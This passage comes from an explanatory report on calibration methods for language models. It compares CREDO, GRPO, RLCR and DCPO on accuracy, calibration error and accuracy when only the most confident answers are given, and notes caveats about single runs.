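The simpler versions of CREDO are more informative about the trade-off than the full method. Without the written analysis, CREDO scored 70.9% in mathematics and 58.7% in programming, about the same as GRPO's averages. Its ECE was 0.096 and 0.048, against GRPO's 0.199 and 0.182. Calibration therefore improved substantially with no sign of lost accuracy, although these are single runs on one starting model and the comparison includes no independent check by another research group.

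Lower accuracy can cancel the benefit of better calibration for someone who wants reliable answers. Fan and colleagues measured each mathematics model's accuracy on only the questions it was most confident about.

| Share of questions answered | GRPO | RLCR | DCPO | CREDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.7% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 98.6% |
| 80% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| 90% | 88.8% | 87.8% | 90.9% | 92.7% |

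If the user can send half the questions to a person, RLCR is more reliable than GRPO on the rest because it ranks its answers better by confidence. This advantage mostly disappears when the model has to answer 80% or more of the questions. The two are then about equally reliable, because RLCR gets fewer answers right overall.
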